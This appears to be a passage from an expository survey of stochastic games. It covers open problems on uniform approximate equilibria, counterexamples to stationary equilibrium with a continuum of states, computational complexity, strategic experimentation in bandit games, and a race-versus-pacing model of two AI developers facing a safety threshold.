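Flesch and colleagues also found that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the points on the edges of the triangle with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). For example, if Ada quits with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2 at date 1 and the cycle then goes on as before, the payoffs are (1, 1½, 1½). An equal split of 4/3 each lies inside the triangle and is not an equilibrium payoff, because the first player who might quit can expect at most 1.

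### Does every undiscounted game have an approximate equilibrium?

A uniform ε-equilibrium is a stronger version of ε-equilibrium in which one strategy profile works for all sufficiently patient players. Nobody can gain more than ε by deviating in any sufficiently long finite game or in any discounted game with δ close enough to 1, and the payoffs are nearly the same in all these games. Nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game has such an equilibrium for every ε > 0, and in July 2026 Neyman still listed this among the foundational open problems of game theory. He also proved that if the answer is yes, every such game has strategies that remain approximate equilibria when the players are slightly wrong about one another's time preferences.

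The answer is yes for these classes of games:

- All games with two players. Mertens and Neyman's theorem covers the zero-sum case, and Vieille proved the rest in 2000.
- Absorbing games with three players, which Solan settled in 1999. The game above belongs to this class.
- Absorbing games between two teams whose members share the same payoffs.
- Games of perfect information with any number of players, by a 1997 theorem of Thuijsman and Raghavan.
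- Irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to every state. These have stationary equilibria.

In an irreducible game, a slight change in strategies changes long-run average payoffs only slightly. In the three-player game, even a tiny chance of quitting eventually ends the game for good, so it can change those payoffs greatly. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2025) extends the result for irreducible games to players who know the transition probabilities only within some range and plan for the worst case in that range.

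Most of the older proofs take stationary equilibria of discounted games, or of slightly modified ones, and find their limit as discounting disappears. In the approximate equilibrium, players mostly follow the limiting profile, occasionally try other actions, and punish anyone whose behaviour fails a statistical test. In 2001, Solan and Vieille found a four-player game that has no approximate equilibrium of this form. The game may have approximate equilibria of other forms, so the example does not settle whether an approximate equilibrium always exists, but it shows that a general proof would need a different method.

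Solan and Vieille proposed a method for quitting games, in which each player can only continue or quit and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. The method looks for a sequence of payoffs in which each term is an equilibrium payoff for the current period if the players expect to receive the next term when nobody quits. In the three-player game, the sequence repeats (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1) forever. Such a sequence gives an equilibrium if the game is sure to end eventually. In general, each term can be only approximately an equilibrium payoff, so the proof must also show that small gains from deviating do not add up over many periods. Solan and Vieille proved this for games in which a player gets 1 by quitting alone and at most 1 by quitting with others. The players then follow a cycle, which may have to grow longer as ε shrinks.

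Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform approximate equilibrium if players can coordinate through an outside device that sends each of them private recommendations in every period. The device bases its recommendations only on its own past signals and does not observe play. In quitting games, a public random number in each period is enough. Economists call an equilibrium that relies on such a number a sunspot equilibrium.

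Two recent papers enlarge the set of games known to need no device. In *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, Solan and Vieille (2025) study absorbing games in which players earn nothing until the game ends and then all receive a positive payoff. A combination of actions is safe if it cannot end the game. Two safe combinations are in the same group if players can get from one to the other by changing one action at a time, using only safe combinations. A group is rectangular if it consists of all combinations of actions drawn from some set for each player. They prove that an approximate equilibrium exists if no group is rectangular.

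A group that is not rectangular allows a joint exit, where two or more players must depart from their usual actions in the same period to end the game. If two players each depart with probability 1/1,000, both will do so in the same period about once in a million periods, and by then each will have departed about a thousand times. The other players can therefore check whether each departs as often as planned, and punish anyone who does not. A player who can end the game alone departs only once, so the others have no frequency to check. In quitting games, the only safe combination is the one in which everyone continues. A single combination counts as a rectangle, so the theorem does not cover quitting games.

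In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) study stopping games, which generalise quitting games by letting payoffs change over time with public random events. They prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. With more players, their proof requires the events to keep supplying fresh randomness, as an endless series of public coin tosses would. The players can then use these events, which quitting games lack, as the public random number that a sunspot equilibrium needs. Simon and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for more than three players without this condition.

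Whether an approximate equilibrium exists can also depend on time passing in separate periods. When players can stop at any instant, a game with three players and constant payoffs may have no approximate equilibrium. Two-player games of this kind have approximate equilibria under mild conditions on how the payoffs vary.

### A continuum of states

Economic models often have states, such as capital or prices, that can take any value in an interval. A stationary strategy then specifies how to randomize over actions in each of infinitely many states. The rule must be measurable, meaning regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined. For decades it was unknown whether such discounted games always have stationary equilibria. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gave two examples with finitely many players and actions that have none.

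In his first example, the current state and actions determine the next state exactly, and players never move simultaneously. The game does not even have an approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies.

A stationary rule can fail when transitions are deterministic. Suppose that the state is a point on a circle and moves by the same irrational fraction of the circumference in every period, so that it never returns to the same place. At each point someone must choose north or south, and two successive choices must differ. A rule that depends on the date can choose north at odd dates and south at even ones. A stationary rule would have to divide the circle into a north part and a south part such that every step leads from one to the other. Both parts would have the same length, since a rotation does not change lengths, and two steps would take the north part back to itself. But a measurable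 set that an irrational rotation leaves in place must cover either the whole circle or none of it, apart from a set of length zero. So no measurable stationary rule exists, even though alternating between north and south works along any single path.

In a game, players could often escape this difficulty by tossing a coin at every point. A counterexample to the existence of stationary equilibrium must therefore also rule out equilibria in which players randomize, which makes it much harder to construct.

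Levy intended the second example to cover the random transitions that most existence theorems assume. In these transitions, the distribution of the next state always has a density relative to one fixed distribution, a condition called absolute continuity. Andrew McLennan discovered that the example was wrong. A corrigendum to the original paper (Levy and McLennan 2014) explains the error and presents a new example by Levy that works. Absolutely continuous transitions therefore do not guarantee a stationary equilibrium either.

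Shapley treated each state as a one-period game whose payoffs depend on what the players expect each possible next state to be worth. A stationary equilibrium selects one equilibrium of each state's game so that the resulting values match those expectations. Fink's fixed-point argument shows that such a selection exists in finite games. With a continuum of states, the argument fails because players can switch between equilibria over ever smaller parts of the state space.

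In the film-or-play game from the chain store section, going to the film together pays (2, 1) and going to the play together pays (1, 2). If we cut the interval of states into thin slices and Ada and Ben choose the film in every other slice and the play in the rest, their average payoffs over any interval, however short, approach 1½ each as the slices get thinner. But the three equilibria of the one-period game pay (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3), so the limit is not an equilibrium in any state, although every profile in the sequence is an equilibrium in all of them. In general, as He and Sun (2017) explain in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, the standard fixed-point theorem does not apply because the set of equilibrium payoffs in a state is usually not convex.

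A fixed point can exist without convexity, so a counterexample needs more than a failure of convexity. *Corrigendum Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2023) identifies circular sets of equilibrium payoffs in the one-period games as a key feature of both Levy's work and the correction. As an artificial example, suppose that payoffs lie in a disc of radius 2 and that, if players expect w in the future, the payoffs available now are the points of the disc at a distance of exactly 1 from w. This set changes smoothly as w moves but never contains w, so no expectation can be correct. If the set also included the points closer to w, it would contain w, and every expectation would be a fixed point. Fink's theorem rules out this arrangement in a game with finitely many states, so a real counterexample has to use a continuum of states to produce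 a similar effect.

### Four ways to restore existence

Each of the known remedies makes the payoff sets convex, at least on average.

In 1992, Nowak and Raghavan added a public random number to every period. If it is below 1/2, Ada and Ben go to the film, and otherwise they go to the play, so each expects exactly 1½ in that state. Such a lottery lets players reach any average of equilibrium payoffs, so the fixed-point theorem applies. This gives a stationary correlated equilibrium, in which strategies depend on the current state and the current random number. The number doesn't affect payoffs or transitions, so Maskin and Tirole's definition would leave it out of the state.

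Duggan's remedy is to include random noise in the state, such as today's weather in a fishery, that does not depend directly on the previous state or actions. If the noise varies continuously, players can use it as their lottery, going to the film for some values and to the play for others. Unlike the public random number, the noise may affect payoffs and later transitions, so it can be payoff-relevant. A stationary strategy may then depend on it even by Maskin and Tirole's standard.

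He and Sun found a condition that covers both remedies and several others. It requires the past to influence the next state only through coarser information than the state itself contains. Suppose firms' investments affect whether demand will be high or low, but the exact level is random, with odds that depend only on the category. Players can then use the exact level as a lottery. In the previous period, only the average payoff within each category matters to them, and they can produce any average they need by choosing different equilibria at different levels. The condition also allows transition densities that are sums of finitely many terms of this kind, so the distribution of a shock may depend on discrete past events, such as whether a firm entered the market. Earlier theorems did not permit this dependence. He and Sun also show that their condition is as weak as it can be for proofs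 that work through one-period games.

Players can also do without extra randomness if they remember the previous state. Barelli and Duggan studied such "semi-Markov" equilibria in 2014. When there are finitely many actions and the next state has a continuous distribution, such an equilibrium can be built from the one with a public lottery. For each previous state, players replace the lottery with a fixed choice of equilibrium in each new state. These choices must leave everyone's expected payoff unchanged after each combination of actions in the previous state, or somebody might want to deviate there. A theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that suitable choices exist because there are only finitely many combinations to match. Different previous states may need different choices, so players have to remember the previous state. They use this memory only to replace the lottery, much as the herders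 used their coin tosses on bare ground to coordinate later.

The counterexamples are therefore no obstacle for models that already contain a continuous shock of the right kind, but they are a greater concern for models without randomness. Levy notes that most early applications of dynamic games in economics assumed deterministic transitions, and his first example shows that such models can lack even approximate stationary equilibria.

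### The cost of computing a stationary equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium can exist and still be very hard to compute. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows this for coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a device draws all players' actions jointly. Each player decides whether to follow the device before learning her action, and nobody gains by refusing. In a game played once, such an equilibrium is easy to compute because the conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the draws.

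In a discounted stochastic game, an approximate version that depends on the date is also easy to compute. Suppose δ = 0.9 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Everything after date 88 is worth less than 0.001 in total, so it hardly matters what players do from then on. We start at date 88, treat it as the last period, and solve one set of linear inequalities for each state. We use the resulting value of each state to calculate the payoffs for date 87, and so on back to date 1. Daskalakis and colleagues also developed a method that lets many players with a shared source of randomness learn such an equilibrium from experience. The time and data it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the game, including the number of players.

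Working backwards may never settle on a stationary equilibrium. Repeating the calculation converges in Shapley's zero-sum games, where each payoff table has only one value. When a table has several equilibria, the payoffs selected at each step can keep changing. In the undiscounted three-player game, they can go from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1), then to (2, 1, 1) and back to (1, 1, 2). A strategy that depends on the date can follow this cycle, but a stationary one needs payoffs that the calculation leaves unchanged.

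Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general algorithm is known, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game played once. The result holds even for two players who never move simultaneously, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error, so the difficulty doesn't come from extreme patience or a demand for great precision. The difficulty disappears if the players' actions can depend on the date.

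Analysts often want an equilibrium with particular payoffs, such as one that gives every player at least some minimum. *ε-stationary Nash equilibria in multi-player stochastic graph games* (Asadi, Brice and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for games in which players take turns and use stationary strategies. Researchers already knew that deciding whether an exact equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The paper allows a small error ε in both the players' incentives and the required payoffs. If an exact solution exists, its algorithm finds an approximate one. The algorithm runs in polynomial time on a hypothetical machine that can guess solutions and call on a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. The approximate decision problem is NP-hard, meaning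 at least as hard as every problem in NP.

One difficulty is that in some games, every stationary equilibrium with the required payoffs includes a probability that is double-exponentially small in the size of the game, such as 2 to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, this is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Written in binary, it has more than a thousand digits after the point, and each increase of n by 1 doubles the number of digits. The algorithm therefore stores probabilities in floating-point form, as a few leading digits and an exponent, which keeps the description of a strategy short enough to work with.

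## Shared experiments and a race between AI developers

This section covers two models. In one, players learn from each other's trials of a risky option, and in the other, two AI developers decide how fast to advance. Both models have Markov equilibria, which researchers have compared with equilibria that use history. Both are also set in continuous time, which creates additional problems.

### Learning from other people's trials

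Suppose Ada and Ben each run an oil company that can drill in an old field or a new one. The old field earns a company 1 per year. The new field is either good or barren. If it is good, a company drilling there makes a find worth 20 every ten years on average, so it earns an average of 2 per year. If it is barren, a company drilling there earns nothing. Both companies see all drilling and finds, and they discount future earnings at 10% a year.

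*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses games of this kind. The state is the probability p that the new field is good, given everything the companies have seen. It falls gradually while they drill there without success and jumps to 1 at the first find.

Drilling in the new field costs a company 1 − 2p per year in expected income. In return, it has a chance of 0.1p per year of making the first find, after which each company earns 2 instead of 1 for ever, an improvement worth 10. The search is therefore worth p per year to the company that drills and another p to its rival. A company on its own would give up when 1 − 2p = p, at a belief of 1/3. To maximize their joint income, both should drill until 1 − 2p = 2p, at a belief of 1/4. With N companies, the efficient stopping point is

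p = μs / [μg + N(g − s)]

where s and g are the incomes from the old field and from a good new one, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate of finds.

At a belief of 1/4, however, a company that drills gives up 1/2 per year for information that is worth only 1/4 to it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, described this free-rider problem in a related model, where information from experiments is a public good. They also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which players experiment more today because good results would lead others to experiment too. The oil example lacks this effect because the first find leaves nothing more to learn.

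Keller and colleagues prove that every Markov equilibrium is inefficient when the state is the common belief. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both companies work full-time in the new field while the belief is above about 0.46. As the belief falls below that level, they gradually move their equipment back, and they never drill in the new field at beliefs below 1/3. If they start at a belief of 1/2, they put at most 6.9 company-years into an unsuccessful search, although 11 would be efficient. If the field is good, they miss it with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

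In other Markov equilibria, the companies take turns drilling. Sharing the burden more equally speeds up the search. But if they switch only finitely many times, the search still ends at 1/3, because the last company to drill has no reason to continue longer than it would alone.

### A threat to stop experimenting

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) examines how much of this inefficiency comes from the Markov restriction. In its model, the risky option's payoff can fluctuate continuously (a diffusion component) as well as arrive in lumps. Players can change their actions only at intervals of length Δ, and the results describe what happens as Δ shrinks to zero.

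Their equilibria have a normal mode and a punishment mode. In the normal mode, everyone uses the risky option as long as the belief is above a low threshold. If one player switches to the safe option too early, play moves to the punishment mode, in which everyone uses the safe option unless the belief is close to 1. A public lottery can later return them to the normal mode. These strategies are not Markov, because players' actions depend on the mode as well as the belief.

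Near the efficient stopping point, the belief is too low for anyone to experiment alone. If Ada stops and the others respond by stopping, she has no reason to start again, so her decision ends the experiment for everyone. She therefore weighs the cost of her own trial against the information from everybody's trials, as a planner would.

The threat is effective only if the experiment would otherwise have had a good chance of continuing. With a diffusion component it does, because over a short interval the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall. If Ada stops for one interval, she saves an amount proportional to Δ, but her expected loss is at least proportional to Δ^(3/4). For Δ = 1/10,000, the saving is 1/10,000 and the loss is at least 1/1,000, apart from constant factors, and the ratio of Δ^(3/4) to Δ grows as Δ shrinks. So if players can revise their actions often enough, Ada loses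 more than she saves by stopping early.

In the limit, the best equilibrium is efficient, while the worst gives players only what they could earn alone. The payoff of the symmetric Markov equilibrium lies between the two.

This threat does not work in the oil example. After the companies' last attempt, both will drill in the new field for ever if somebody has found oil, and both will stop if nobody has, whatever Ada did. She therefore cannot be punished, so no equilibrium of the game with separate periods continues the search below the point at which a lone company would stop. Strategies that use history can still speed up the search. As Δ shrinks, both companies can work full-time in the new field almost until the belief reaches 1/3, instead of slowing down from 0.46.

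Between these cases are games in which lump-sum payoffs are good news but not proof. Without an informative diffusion component, efficiency is possible only if one success at the efficient stopping point leaves the belief no higher than the point at which a lone player would stop. Otherwise a deviator would continue alone after good news, which weakens the punishment. In one of the paper's examples, five players try an option that succeeds five times as often if it is good. The stopping points are:

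| Case | Belief at which experiments stop |
|---|---|
| Efficient play | 0.270 |
| Best equilibrium with history | 0.399 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.450 |
| One player alone | 0.455 |

A single success would raise the belief from 0.27 to about 0.65, which is too high for full efficiency. If continuous fluctuations also carried even a little information, the best equilibrium would be efficient in the limit. Hörner and colleagues caution that this sharp contrast depends on very short intervals between decisions.

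*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one success proved that a risky option was good. It compares groups whose members' risky options all had the same unknown quality with groups in which each member's option was good or bad independently. In the best equilibrium, subjects would use the same stopping rule in both kinds of group. Instead, those who could learn from each other experimented less, switched options more often, and more often left one person to experiment alone. This resembles the turn-taking of Markov equilibria, but there are many such equilibria, and the experiment does not show that subjects played any particular one.

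The results also change if players cannot see each other's outcomes. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns. When outcomes are public, every Nash equilibrium has the same number of trials of a bad option, and that number is inefficiently low. Players can still time these trials differently, so a game with one symmetric Markov equilibrium can have a continuum of subgame-perfect payoffs. When outcomes are private, the players no longer share a belief that could serve as the state. One player may continue after a failure so that the other thinks she has succeeded and keeps trying too. In equilibria without randomization, the number of failed trials is then at least the efficient number and at most twice that.

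### What a strategy means in continuous time

In a game with separate periods, strategies and chance determine what happens one period at a time. In continuous time there is no next moment, so there can be equilibria with no counterpart in discrete time. Keller and colleagues found Markov equilibria of their game in which players swap roles infinitely often, in ever shorter turns. Since nobody has a last turn, the search can continue almost to the efficient stopping point, though too slowly. If a player skips its turn, the belief stays too high for its rival's turn to begin, so strategies that depend only on the belief can still deter skipping. Renault and colleagues point out that when outcomes are private, players in continuous time could also signal what they know by switching back and forth in an instant, without lowering their payoffs.

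A profile of strategies may also fail to determine a single path. Suppose a firm's rule is to advance at full speed unless it is exactly level with a slower target, in which case it matches the target's speed. Once the firm draws level, it could either stay with the target or overtake it. Overtaking is consistent with the rule because the firm is then level only for an instant, and its speed at a single instant does not affect its position.

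Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh encountered this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They let a firm move at any average of the speeds its strategy prescribes at almost identical states, and they define each firm's payoff from a strategy profile as its payoff on the path that is best for it among those this rule permits. In equilibrium, a single path must give both firms these payoffs. Their proof that a firm always has a Markov best reply to a Markov rival relies on this convention, because the reply alternates so finely between full speed and a standstill that the convention lets the firm move at any speed.

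### Two AI developers and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. They ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities, A₁ and A₂, at any speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold X, such as the progress of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The state consists of A₁, A₂ and X. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above X. Once the higher capability exceeds X by a distance D, disaster arrives at a rate λ(D), called the hazard, which is constant or increases with D. A hazard of 0.1 per year means a chance of just under 10% that disaster occurs over the next year.

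Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0

and firm 2's profits have the same form with the roles reversed. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing. The discount rate r is above α − β, which keeps the value of joint growth finite.

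Under the racing profile, both firms always move at full speed. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses its best reply, which may be to race for a while and then pause. If the firms are tied below the safety threshold, they race up to it and then follow it at speed g. If they are tied slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are tied far above it, they race.

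### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, profits grow at rate α − β, but the firms survive each instant only with the odds that λ allows. As multiples of the current annual profit, the two values are

pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

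racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing pays at least as much if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. Take α = 0.4, β = 0.2, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, with time in years. The boundary is then a hazard of 0.1:

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Profiles that are Markov equilibria |
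|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Both |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.86 | Pacing |

Below the boundary, the firms do not pace for ever from this starting point in any Markov equilibrium. A firm that races from a tie faces the same hazard as if both raced, and its rival cannot take more of its profit than a racing rival would. Each firm can therefore secure the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does. "Low" risk in this sense may still be high in absolute terms, since racing at a hazard of 0.05 a year gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years.

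Racing remains a Markov equilibrium up to a second, higher boundary, (1 − g)α, which is 0.2 here. A firm that slows down alone gives up more than if both slowed down, because its rival keeps advancing. Above this boundary, a leader at the safety threshold would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never stopped racing, because it avoids risk until the rival catches up.

Between the boundaries, both firms prefer pacing but may keep racing because neither gains by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with a hazard that rises with D, in which a leader could slow down until its rival draws level and then race again. Against a rival that always races, slowing down in this way is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial profit rate, while racing at once is worth 0.3448 times that rate. In the pacing equilibrium, slowing down is worthwhile because the rival will also slow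 down when it catches up.

Even that equilibrium does not lead to restraint from every starting point. In the table's example, with a hazard of 0.15, tied firms above the threshold pause only if the threshold will reach them within about a year, and otherwise they race forever.

If the hazard rises with D, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. When the hazard is constant, faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, which are 0.04 and 0.08 at g = 0.8.

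### What changes when firms use history

Permanent pacing can be an equilibrium in Markov strategies in this model, unlike cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks away gains a visible lead, which is part of the state, so its rival can respond without remembering what happened. A trigger strategy, under which both firms race forever after any departure from pacing, works only if pacing pays at least as much as racing, which is also the condition for the pacing equilibrium in Markov strategies. But the trigger argument extends to more general profit functions if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, which makes the threat of racing credible.

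When the effective hazard is below the lower boundary and the firms are impatient enough, racing for ever is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie at the threshold. The Markov restriction then loses nothing from that starting point. The proof shows that each firm can secure the racing value and that every other path gives the two firms less in total. The condition on impatience is

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

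With the table's α and β, the right-hand side is 1. To meet the condition at a hazard of 0.05, the firms would have to value a dollar of profit a year from now at less than 39 cents, but r = 0.3 implies 74 cents. For more patient firms, permanent pacing is still impossible at such a low hazard, but the theorem does not exclude other outcomes.

Patient firms can sometimes use history to earn more than they would by pacing. With a constant hazard between the two boundaries, this is possible if r + λ is below α, so that a racing firm's profits grow faster than discounting and risk reduce their value. An example is r = 0.25 and λ = 0.12, with the other numbers unchanged. The firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both race forever if either departs from the schedule. They accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid, so the arrangement may be worse for everyone else. The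 result compares this arrangement only with the pacing equilibrium, so another Markov equilibrium might earn them as much.

For r > α and g > 1/2, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold. If one firm pauses, its rival still has reason to avoid a disaster, because the rival would lose everything too. This guarantees the paused firm a minimum payoff. Using that minimum as the value of later play gives a higher minimum, and repeating the step raises it toward a limit. Too much early risk would push the firms' payoffs below that limit, so it can't occur in equilibrium.

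If the guarantee exceeds the value of racing, no equilibrium from that starting point has the firms racing forever. The hazard can need to be extreme for the guarantee to be that high relative to racing. With α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and r = g = 0.8, it must exceed about 4 per year, a rate at which racing firms would survive for three months on average. The racing profile stops being a Markov equilibrium at a much lower hazard, 0.08 per year.

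### Hidden progress and other limits

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In an extension, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until deployment, and only deployed capabilities affect profits and risk. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the example with r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, joint pacing is possible in Nash equilibrium with a delay of up to about six months at a constant hazard of 0.11, and up to about 3.1 years at 0.15. At 0.2 or more, it is possible with any delay. These results suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators.

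The model leaves out several things that could change the boundaries. It has only two firms, which cannot speed up safety research, and it considers only strategies without randomization. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also cared about the harm to others. Both firms also know the hazard and the location of the safety threshold, so the model does not cover firms that disagree about the hazard. In the table's example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.05 would prefer joint racing, while one that believed it was 0.15 would prefer joint pacing.
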